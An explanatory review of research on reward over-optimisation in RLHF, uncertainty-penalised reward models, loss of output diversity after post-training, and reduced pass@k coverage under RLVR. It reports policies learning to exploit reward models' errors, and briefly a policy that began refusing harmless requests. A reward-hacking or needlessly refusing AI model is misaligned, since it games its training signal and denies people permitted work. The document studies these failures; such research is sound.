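A reward model learns from a limited set of answers, and the policy soon starts to write different ones. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how well reward models judge these new answers. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and collected the answers that policies wrote during training. They checked whether each answer contained any token that the small model's training data did not support at that point in the text. The small model agreed with the large one about which of two answers was better 75.9% of the time when the answers had no such tokens, but only 58.1% of the time when they did, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Answers with unsupported tokens also became more common as training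 went on.

Optimisation favours the errors that raise the score, so the errors do more harm than they would if they cancelled out. Suppose 100 mediocre answers all deserve a score of 0.5. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score among the 100 will be about 0.63. With a standard deviation of 0.30, it will be about 1.25.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed this effect when a reward model picked the best of many answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates per problem. When they subtracted a penalty for unfamiliar answers, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 candidates. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. They did not train the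 policy, but training against a reward model rewards the same errors.

### How to estimate the uncertainty

An ordinary reward model outputs a single score, so the uncertainty has to come from elsewhere. The most common source, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), is disagreement within an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random seed or training sample. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to combine the scores, which it traces to Coste and colleagues (2024): taking the average, taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

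In the earlier example, five reward models all give one answer a 7 and give another answer 10, 10, 10, 3 and 2. Both answers average 7. The minimum score is 7 for the first answer and 2 for the second. Subtracting half the variance from the average gives 7 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Both penalties therefore favour the first answer, although three of the five models scored the second higher.

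Ensembles miss any error that their members share. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) used ten reward models that were small output layers on one large network, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total. Such an ensemble takes little compute to train, but all ten members depend on the same features of the text. Separately trained models can also make the same mistakes. Dai and colleagues trained policies on the minimum or the variance-penalised average of four reward models, and the policies still learned to exploit them. They suggest that all four overrated the same unfamiliar answers, which would have left little disagreement to penalise.

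A probabilistic reward model outputs a mean and a spread for each answer's score. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains one, called PURM, on ordinary preference pairs. A wider spread moves the predicted preference toward 50–50, which reduces the training loss when the model ranks a pair wrongly and increases it when it ranks the pair correctly. The model therefore learns to give wide spreads to the kinds of answer it often misjudges.

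PURM penalises an answer by the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other answers, rather than by the spread of its own distribution. As a result, a less certain answer can be penalised less. If all the other answers share one distribution, an answer with that same distribution has an overlap of 1, while an answer with the same mean but ten times the spread has an overlap of only 0.44. Even so, overlap worked better than the raw spread when Sun and colleagues tried both. The best win rate against GPT-4o's answers was 54.7% with PURM, 49.1% with an ordinary reward model, 50.3% with an ensemble's minimum and 47.8% with a variance penalty. Each figure is the peak of a training run, so luck may account for some of the smaller differences.

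*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PET, which builds pessimism into the reward model and needs no separate estimate of uncertainty. Each training step takes the answer that the current reward model scores highest out of 64 samples and lowers its score relative to typical answers. Another training term keeps the model accurate on human preference data, so an answer can keep a high score only if those data support it. The policy can then directly maximise the finished model's cautious score.

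Other methods penalise unfamiliarity directly. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the policy, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was unfamiliar. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured how far an answer lies from the reference policy's answers in a compressed representation inside the reward model. Answers that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers in their experiments, but a good answer of a new kind might be an outlier too.

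Choosing the most familiar answer can work better than relying on a poor reward model. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Yu and colleagues got 1.7% correct when the reward model chose among 512 answers and 22.1% when they chose the most familiar answer instead. The improvement is large, but it comes from preferring whatever the language model typically writes.

### One formula for the penalties

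Hahami and colleagues derive the ensemble rules from a single idea. Treat an answer's reward r as uncertain, with distribution p. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The answer's adjusted reward is the lowest total the adversary can achieve:

adjusted reward = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β log E[ exp(−r/β) ]

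where the last average is over p. When β is very large, the adversary can hardly change anything and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, it becomes the lowest possible reward, which for an ensemble is the minimum. If p is a normal distribution, the formula reduces to

adjusted reward = mean − variance / (2β)

Hahami and colleagues set this β equal to the strength of the policy's KL penalty, although they note that the two need not match. Flipping the signs in the formula gives β log E[exp(r/β)], so that uncertainty raises the reward. If r is normally distributed, this equals the mean plus variance/(2β). The table compares a familiar answer with an unusual one at β = 0.1.

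| Answer | Mean | Spread | With penalty | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Unusual | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.35 |

The unusual answer looks better on average but loses once the penalty applies. It would win only if its spread were below 0.15.

Suppose the reference policy gives the familiar answer 15 times as often as the unusual one. At the KL-regularised optimum, training on the mean rewards reduces this ratio to about 5.5, while training on the penalised rewards raises it to about 440. With the bonus, the unusual answer becomes about 14 times as common as the familiar one.

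A penalty can also give different rewards to answers with the same mean score. If two correct answers both have a mean of 0.90, but one has a spread of 0.05 and the other 0.15, their adjusted rewards differ by 0.10. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by about 2.7. Reward models are trained on fewer examples of rare kinds of answer and are usually less certain about them, so the penalty tends to widen any imbalance already in the reference policy.

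The simple version of the formula can be too harsh. With β = 1, it subtracts half the variance from the mean. For the five scores of 10, 10, 10, 3 and 2, this gives 0.2, which is lower than any of the scores, while the exact formula gives 3.3. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the simple version for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate the rest of the distribution's shape. Even the variance estimate is unreliable, with a typical error of about 71% for an ensemble of five. For the unusual answer in the table, that is an error of about 0.32 in a penalty of 0.45.

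### Missing knowledge and real disagreement

A reward model may be uncertain about an answer because it has seen too few similar ones, as with a proof that uses an unfamiliar technique. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more labels would resolve it. The model may also be uncertain because people disagree, as with a poem that half of its readers love and half dislike. More labels would measure that split more precisely but wouldn't remove it, so this uncertainty is called aleatoric.

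An ensemble mostly detects missing knowledge. Five reward models trained on plenty of data can all learn that readers split 50–50 over the poem, and their scores will then agree. Sun and colleagues tested this by reversing a growing share of the preference labels. PURM's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell, as it should, because the labels become consistent again once nearly all are reversed. The ensemble's uncertainty did not follow this pattern, and it did not respond to missing knowledge either. It was about the same on familiar conversations as on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese, while PURM's was clearly higher on the unfamiliar material.

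PURM combines both kinds of uncertainty in one number and penalises them alike. The penalty on the unfamiliar proof should shrink as labels accumulate, but the penalty on the poem is permanent, and a policy trained under it will prefer poems that nobody objects to. Hahami and colleagues point out that the standard training loss turns a 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same label, so the reward model may never learn which answers people disagree about.

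### Pessimism in place of a KL penalty

Advocates of pessimism can answer that a KL penalty, the usual alternative, restricts the policy more. It penalises every departure from the reference policy, including those the verifier can judge well, whereas an uncertainty penalty applies only to answers the verifier is unsure about.

Xu and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts, using models with 1 billion parameters. The table gives the share of summaries that another language model preferred to a human-written one, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

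| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward became useless, while the policy trained on PET's reward performed about as well as the best conventional policy, despite moving about twelve times as far from the starting model. Adding a KL penalty to PET made the result worse. PET can therefore replace the KL penalty in this setting, but its lead of 0.6 percentage points over the best conventional policy is too small to show that moving further improved the summaries.

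Dai and colleagues report something similar for a method that gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and doesn't change the values of other tokens. Their policies kept improving at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had begun to get worse. The restriction is severe where it applies, because the policy loses any good answer that needs an unsupported token.

A large divergence does not show that a policy's answers are varied. For example, a policy that always writes the same 50-token summary of a post has no variety. If the reference policy would have given each of those tokens a probability of 10%, the first policy's divergence on that post is still 115, almost the same as PET's average.

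### Rewarding uncertain answers instead

Some researchers do the opposite and reward the policy for exploring uncertain answers. Which approach makes sense depends largely on whether anyone will check the answers. PET assumes a fixed set of preference data, so if the reward model overrates an unusual answer, nothing corrects it. In online RLHF, people or a stronger model label new answers between rounds of training, so trying an uncertain answer produces the data needed to remove the uncertainty.

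Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that a common theoretical form of this bonus fails. It leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged under the usual KL penalty, and under several other divergences it favours answers that the reference policy already gives often. Earlier methods based on it worked in practice because their implementations departed from the theory. The paper's replacement more strongly encourages answers that are rare under the reference policy, using rarity as a proxy for uncertainty.

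They measured variety directly, as the share of distinct word sequences in the sampled answers, and it hardly changed. For four-word sequences, the share was 84.2% without the bonus and between 84.2% and 84.5% with it. Coverage improved more. They trained on about 12,000 mathematics problems that the reference policy had failed to solve in two attempts. Average pass@16 on three benchmarks rose from 56.9% to about 62%, and on a 2025 competition from 23.2% to as much as 29.5%. An automatic verifier judged correctness, so the gain shows the value of exploring rare answers when they can be checked reliably, but not that rewarding a reward model's uncertainty is safe. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) also reports higher pass@k and more varied output after training a model to produce sets of answers that are accurate and use different reasoning strategies.

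Uncertainty can also be a reason to give several answers. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) replace the single reward with a set of possible reward functions. They take the best score in a group of answers under each function, then average these best scores over the functions.

Suppose two functions are equally likely, one accepting only answer A and the other only answer B. With two answers per group, a policy that always gives A scores 0.5, and one that gives A and B equally often scores 0.75. If the function that accepts A is instead 70% likely, the best policy gives A 70% of the time. An ensemble minimum would score A, B and any wrong answer at zero, because at least one function rejects each of them.

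GX-Chen and colleagues compared this objective with two pessimistic ones on mathematics problems, using eight simulated judges of which six, three or one had the right answer. Their method held up better than both the ensemble minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation. Pessimism is likely to struggle when most judges are wrong. If three of the eight judges accept the correct answer, its mean score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so its adjusted reward is about −0.11. An answer that every judge rejects gets 0, so the penalty favours it over the correct one. The three-judge condition is a harsh test, because the experimenters gave most of the judges wrong answers, whereas pessimism is meant for a reward model that is mostly right and fails on unfamiliar text.

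### Few measurements of variety under a penalty

The evidence that pessimism narrows good behaviour is mostly theoretical. Xu, Sun, Dai and their colleagues judge their methods by win rates, rewards and KL divergence, and Yu and colleagues by accuracy. None of these measures shows how many different good answers a policy still gives. GX-Chen and colleagues report higher pass@k on an unseen competition for a policy trained with their objective, but pass@k rises even when only accuracy improves.

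The evidence on this question is indirect and mixed. When Sun and colleagues set PURM's penalty to five times its best value, the policy failed to explore and did not learn a stable strategy. At the best value, the penalty prevented another kind of narrowing. The policy trained on an ordinary reward model had started to refuse harmless requests, while the one trained with PURM answered them normally. A policy that exploits its verifier can narrow to the answers the verifier overrates, so a moderate penalty may preserve more good answers than it removes.

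A direct test would train policies with and without the penalty to the same quality, as judged by something other than the reward model, and then count the distinct good strategies in their answers. It would also have to check whether the unusual answers that the penalty suppressed were errors or good answers, because the count alone cannot show this.

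## Loss of variety after training on human preferences

An influential early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2023), compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, on summarisation and instruction following. Models trained with RLHF performed better on inputs unlike the training data, but their output was less varied. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, variety in summarisation fell both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts, on several measures of wording and meaning. In instruction following there was no meaningful difference. These measures do not separate good answers from bad ones.

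### How a small majority comes to dominate

A reward model can narrow a policy even if it learns people's preferences perfectly. Developers usually train one with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability p of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The reward gap is therefore log(p / (1 − p)). Putting this gap into the formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives a result that Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove for two answers:

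π*(A) / π*(B) = ( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

Suppose that 80% of raters prefer A to B, a ratio of 4 to 1, and the reference policy gives A and B equally often. At β = 0.1 the formula raises that ratio to the tenth power, so the best policy gives A about a million times as often as B. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β in preference training at 0.01 to 0.1. The table shows how often the best policy gives A rather than B.

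| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues give the example of a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates work, a policy that kept the 60–40 split would almost certainly try them within 16 attempts. The best policy at β = 0.1 would have only a 24% chance of doing so.

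They also say that even if people hardly care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, the best policy would still choose the same one nearly always. That depends on β. If people prefer one synonym 51% of the time, the best policy chooses it nearly always at β = 0.01 but only 60% of the time at β = 0.1.

Once ratings are pooled, an 80–20 split for A over B looks the same whether every rater is somewhat torn or a fifth of them firmly prefer B. In the second case, that fifth would almost never get the answer they want. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also cites evidence that annotators tend to favour text the model already gave high probability before preference training, even when the answers are equally correct. The majority's preference and the reference policy then both favour the same answer. If A starts out 15 times as common as B and 55% of raters prefer it,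 the best policy at β = 0.1 makes it about 110 times as common.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model, has the same optimum. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The stories were well written, but the doctor often had the same name and relationship to the patient.

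### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning, so comparing a finished model with its base model (the model trained only to predict text) cannot show which stage reduced variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, April 2026) separated the stages using Olmo 3, a family of language models with public checkpoints from every stage. It studied 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters and all trained from the same base model.

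The Think lineage learns to reason at length before answering. It went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by QwQ-32B and the model from *DeepSeek-R1*, then DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The Instruct lineage answers directly. It started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning, was fine-tuned on about 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources, and then went through its own DPO and reinforcement learning. Six RL-Zero models were trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO.

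Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries, stories and contested questions. They removed the written-out reasoning and compared only the final answers. Their main measure, semantic diversity, is the average distance between the embeddings of two answers to the same prompt. The table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

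| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost almost all of the diversity it would lose while learning to imitate other models, before any verifier scored its answers. Preference training reduced diversity much more in the Instruct model, which had more left at that stage. DPO lowered its diversity by 53 points on one set of news summaries and 44 on another. A GPT model acting as judge supplied some of the preference pairs, so the preferences were not purely human.

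On story prompts, Think's responses varied more in wording than the base model's but less in meaning. A measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the narrowing. They made the Think models skip their reasoning and report that diversity did not recover on any task, but their figures contradict this for summaries. The final Think model's diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and roughly doubled on the two sets of news articles. However, the summaries became much worse. On Reddit posts, the share that a judge model preferred to the reference summary fell from 38% to 13%, so the recovered variety may consist largely of bad summaries. In mathematics, skipping the reasoning reduced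 accuracy and did not restore diversity, which supports their view that the narrowing lies in what the model learned.

### Removed errors and lost good answers

For the six tasks whose answers a program can check, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. They divide the fall in diversity among correct answers by the fall among all answers, and treat the result as the share of the loss that is genuine narrowing. They attribute the rest to the removal of errors.

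On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, diversity among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.050. The falls are 0.121 and 0.085, so about 70% of the loss is genuine narrowing. The paper's text gives somewhat different shares from those that its per-task averages imply:

| Task | Genuine narrowing, stated | Implied by the averages for Think and Instruct |
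|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 83.4% | 91–95% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 57–64% | 65–70% |
| MATH-Algebra | 57–64% | 70–71% |
| MATH-Geometry | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% | about 10% for Instruct |

The disagreement is largest for MBPP. The averages imply that 38% of Instruct's loss there comes from removed errors, so the two shares may be swapped in the text. If so, genuine narrowing accounts for most of the loss on five of the six tasks, and code is not the clear exception the paper describes.

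HumanEval still looks different, but the base model solves so few of the problems that the comparison is weak. The measure for correct answers requires at least two correct answers per problem, so it covers only the few problems that the base model can solve repeatedly, but nearly all the problems for the trained models. The paper also gives the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another.

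Even where most of the loss is real, it may be small in absolute terms. The base model's correct answers on GSM8K have a Vendi score (the effective number of distinct answers) of only 1.7, and the trained models' correct answers score between 1.3 and 1.6 on most of the checkable tasks. Part of the drop may also come from standardised phrasing, which affects embedding distance as well. When the reasoning is removed, two answers that reached the same result by different routes can look identical.

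The narrowing makes it less useful to sample several answers and take the most frequent one, a common way to improve accuracy. This voting helps more when the errors differ from sample to sample. On MATH-Algebra, one RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. Voting over 16 answers added 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as diverse, and 7 for the Think model.

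### How much of this comes from imitation

The Olmo 3 results suggest that imitating a narrow set of examples causes much of the narrowing that people attribute to verifiers. Olmo 3 Think learned from only two teacher models. When developers trained it further on broader data to make Olmo 3 Instruct, it regained a median of 40% of the diversity it had lost.

The 93% figure for RL-Zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because reinforcement learning often changed these models very little and so gave them little opportunity to narrow. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. After longer training on code, one RL-Zero model did improve on HumanEval, from 1.6% to 66.5%. Its overall diversity stayed slightly above the base model's, but diversity among its correct programs was 0.071, compared with 0.123 for the base model. By a measure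 that compares program structure, however, the correct programs were almost as varied as before.

Training with a verifier can also narrow a policy that has already been trained by imitation. In Instruct's last training stage, diversity on GSM8K fell from 0.141 to 0.078, a loss equal to 37% of the base model's diversity. Accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%, so this stage removed few errors, and diversity among correct answers fell by nearly half.

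A model trained to imitate another model's answers may inherit narrowing that a verifier caused in its teacher. DeepSeek's model, one of the two teachers for Olmo 3 Think, was trained by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. The Olmo 3 comparison measures only the student, so it cannot show how much of the teachers' uniformity came from that training.

Supervised fine-tuning can also restore variety when the examples are varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, tested four small instruction-trained models. It measured the chance that two of a model's answers to the same prompt match, and divided it by the chance that two people's answers match. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so they repeated themselves too often. After fine-tuning on roughly 3,000 examples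 of real people's answers, all four models were within 10% of the human level on every survey.

On programming problems, two of the models started out more varied than human programmers and two less varied. Fine-tuning on accepted human programs moved all four toward the human level. A theorem in the paper explains why enough such data should bring a model close to that level from either side. If p is the human distribution and q the model's, their chances of coincidence can differ by at most √KL(p ‖ q). At a divergence of 0.01, they differ by at most 0.1.

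Fine-tuning on a small amount of data can make the problem worse. One model began near the human level on an American survey, and early fine-tuning raised its ratio to 2.22 before more examples lowered it. The remedy also requires a large sample from the population the model should resemble. Developers can collect one for opinion surveys, but they would struggle to collect one of valid proofs for a theorem that few people have proved.

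### Whether different models give the same answers

If many developers train on similar data and preferences, users may see the same few answers whichever model they choose. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Artificial Hivemind*, using 26,000 real user requests with no single right answer. For 100 of these, they sampled 50 answers from each model and measured the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings are identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

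Jiang and colleagues' main example was a request for a metaphor about time. They reported that 1,250 answers from 25 models formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Two models from the Qwen family also produced the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) disputed much of this evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what each answer compared time to, including 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of those 2,150 answers, thieves in 4.5% and weavers in 3.3%. The two-cluster description is therefore wrong, but the answers were even more concentrated on one idea than it implied, with many rare alternatives. Answers about time were also among the least varied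 of those for the twelve topics they tested.

The more serious objection is that Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which had a similarity of only about 0.11. Two answers on one topic will always look alike by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models' answers are therefore more alike than a shared topic explains, but by much less than the original comparison suggested.

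Neither paper compares the models with people, who have also described time as a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Both papers study finished models, so their results cannot show that preference training caused the repetition.

*Artificial Hivemind* also reports a result that bears more directly on verifiers and that the reanalysis does not address. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models, judge models and ordinary language models tracked human ratings less well on answers of similar overall quality that annotators disagreed about. In such cases, a reward model may score one answer higher when neither is better, and training then amplifies that arbitrary gap.

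### Whether users can still ask for something else

Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking a model to depart from its usual answer helps somewhat. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

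A narrow default does limited harm if the model can still give other answers when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested whether training a model toward one view also removes its ability to give others. They used everyday dilemmas whose two options express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model toward each value. They ran supervised fine-tuning on three models, DPO on one and RLHF on another.

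The models soon defaulted to the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the training data left out. With more training, or with a weaker KL penalty in the RLHF and DPO runs, they became less able to choose the opposite side when a prompt described that view and told them to follow it. This loss appeared later when models answered in their own words than when they picked an option, and some that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

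Dierking and colleagues then checked whether the models were refusing the instruction or no longer understood it. They asked the models which of the two options expressed a given view, without asking them to adopt it. On most questions where the models failed to follow the instruction, they also could not identify the matching option. Refusals explained only a small share of the failures.

A little further training largely restored the models' ability to follow the opposing view. Dierking and colleagues took Llama models that had lost nearly all of this ability and trained them only to identify which option matched which view. Within a small number of updates, the models identified the right option and followed either view on over 90% of new questions, and they mostly kept their trained default. The training questions closely resembled the test instructions, so some of the recovery may come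 from practice at a similar task. The original training was also deliberately one-sided, while developers of real products combine many aims. Still, the quick recovery suggests that developers can give a model a firm default without leaving it unable to do otherwise.

### When narrowing is the aim

Developers often want a narrower model because, as Dierking and colleagues acknowledge, post-training is meant to make good behaviour reliable and bad behaviour rare. In the Olmo 3 study, Think lost 63% of the base model's diversity on stories, but a judge model chose its stories 97% of the time. That trade-off helps someone who wants one good story but may not help someone who wants twenty different story ideas.

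Amplifying the majority preference can also correct mistakes in the data. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the preference dataset they used, and that much of this is probably random error. If all of it came from independent errors, each rater would choose the worse answer about a quarter of the time. A policy that chose answers in proportion to the raters' votes would do the same, and amplifying the majority would almost eliminate these errors. But amplification would also suppress a real minority preference, so justifying it requires knowing why the raters disagree.

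A safety argument for narrowing follows from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023). They treat a language model trained on internet text as a predictor of what its data sources would contain. Such a model could continue a prompt as a careful researcher would, but it could also predict what a dangerous AI system would write, possibly without its users noticing. Hubinger and colleagues propose conditioning the model, which means restricting its predictions to situations that produce desirable outputs. Prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can all do this. On this view, some of a base model's variety is behaviour that nobody should be able to sample by accident. Hubinger and colleagues are less certain that a model can still be treated as a predictor after RLHF.

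This argument supports removing dangerous behaviour, which is much narrower than removing variety in general. Careful researchers disagree with one another and solve problems in different ways, so a model that predicted them well would still give varied answers. If a verifier scores some of those answers slightly lower, training on its scores can remove them without making the model any safer.

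## Fewer problems solved over many attempts

Models trained with a pass-or-fail check no longer find some of the correct answers they found before, and on some problems they no longer find any of them.

The best-known evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

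### How both results can be true

Suppose a test has ten problems. Before training, a policy solves nine of them with probability 0.02 per attempt and the tenth with probability 0.01. Training raises the probability to 0.5 for each of the nine and lowers it to zero for the tenth.

| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 45% |
| 8 | 14% | 90% |
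| 64 | 70% | 90% |
| 256 | 99% | 90% |

Losing the tenth problem lowers the average solve rate by 0.1 percentage points at one attempt and by about 9 points at 256. The improvement on the other nine is very large at one attempt but adds little at 256, because the untrained policy already solved each of them 99.4% of the time. The untrained policy has the higher average solve rate from 126 attempts onward.

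Real models show the same pattern. After RLVR, a 7-billion-parameter model had more Minerva problems that it solved on nearly every attempt, but also more that it failed on every attempt. On a 2024 competition, nearly all the problems that a trained model could solve were ones that its starting model could also solve.

Yue and colleagues then ran their own training to look for a cause. Over one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six RLVR algorithms gave similar results. Using 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 helped slightly, but the starting model still solved more problems at large k. Adding a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. They also raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's. This recovered only part of the lost coverage, so lower entropy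 does not fully explain the loss.

### Most updates cannot extend coverage

Yuan, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain the pattern by looking at which problems the updates come from. If a policy solves a problem with probability p per attempt, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A small increase in p raises it at a rate of

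k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

For k = 256, this rate is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. A problem with one correct rollout out of eight has an estimated p of 1/8, so its pass@256 is already within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Further training on that problem can make the policy more reliable, but it cannot increase the number of problems solved in 256 attempts. Even in the first epoch (one pass through the training problems), most updates came from problems with at least one success.

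A problem solved once in eight rollouts may have a p well below 1/8. A problem with p = 0.01 produces at least one success in 7.7% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is only 92%, so it can still improve. Yuan, Chen and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by treating every value of p as equally likely before the rollouts. On that assumption, 97% of the potential gain in pass@256 comes from problems that had no success. They use the same calculation in a proposed remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating.

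This argument explains why most updates fail to raise pass@256, but not why pass@256 falls. A policy that settles on one correct solution to a problem still solves it. Pass@256 can fall only if training on some problems makes the policy worse at others, which is possible because the same parameters produce every answer.

The experiments fit that explanation. Yuan, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The share of training problems it solved in at least seven of the eight rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. After epoch 5, success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on a separate set stayed near 72%. On Minerva and OlympiadBench, two harder benchmarks not used in training, average pass@1 (success in a single attempt) went from 37.3%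 at epoch 5 to 37.7% at epoch 20, while pass@256 (at least one success in 256 attempts) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

In another experiment, each model was trained only on problems with a given number of successes. The model trained on problems with no observed success ended with a higher pass@256 than the starting model on the difficult benchmarks. Pass@256 tended to fall for models trained on problems with more successes, and to fall further as the number of successes rose.

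These runs gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, so training could use groups with no correct answer, from which GRPO would learn nothing. Training made the sampled mistakes less likely, which left more probability for all other answers, including correct ones. The policy could also already solve many of the problems in these groups, given enough attempts. If it has a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it still has an 87% chance of failing all eight rollouts. The improvement may therefore come partly from keeping such problems solvable and only partly from solving new ones.

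### Gains hidden by larger losses

Yue and colleagues took the fall in pass@k at large k as evidence that RLVR adds no new reasoning ability. Yuan, Chen and colleagues object that an average can fall even when the model learns to solve some new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. They counted the gains and losses across 976 problems from three benchmarks. Before training, the model solved 711 of these within 256 attempts and failed the other 265. By epoch 20, it had learned to solve 38 of the 265 and could no longer solve 152 of the 711.

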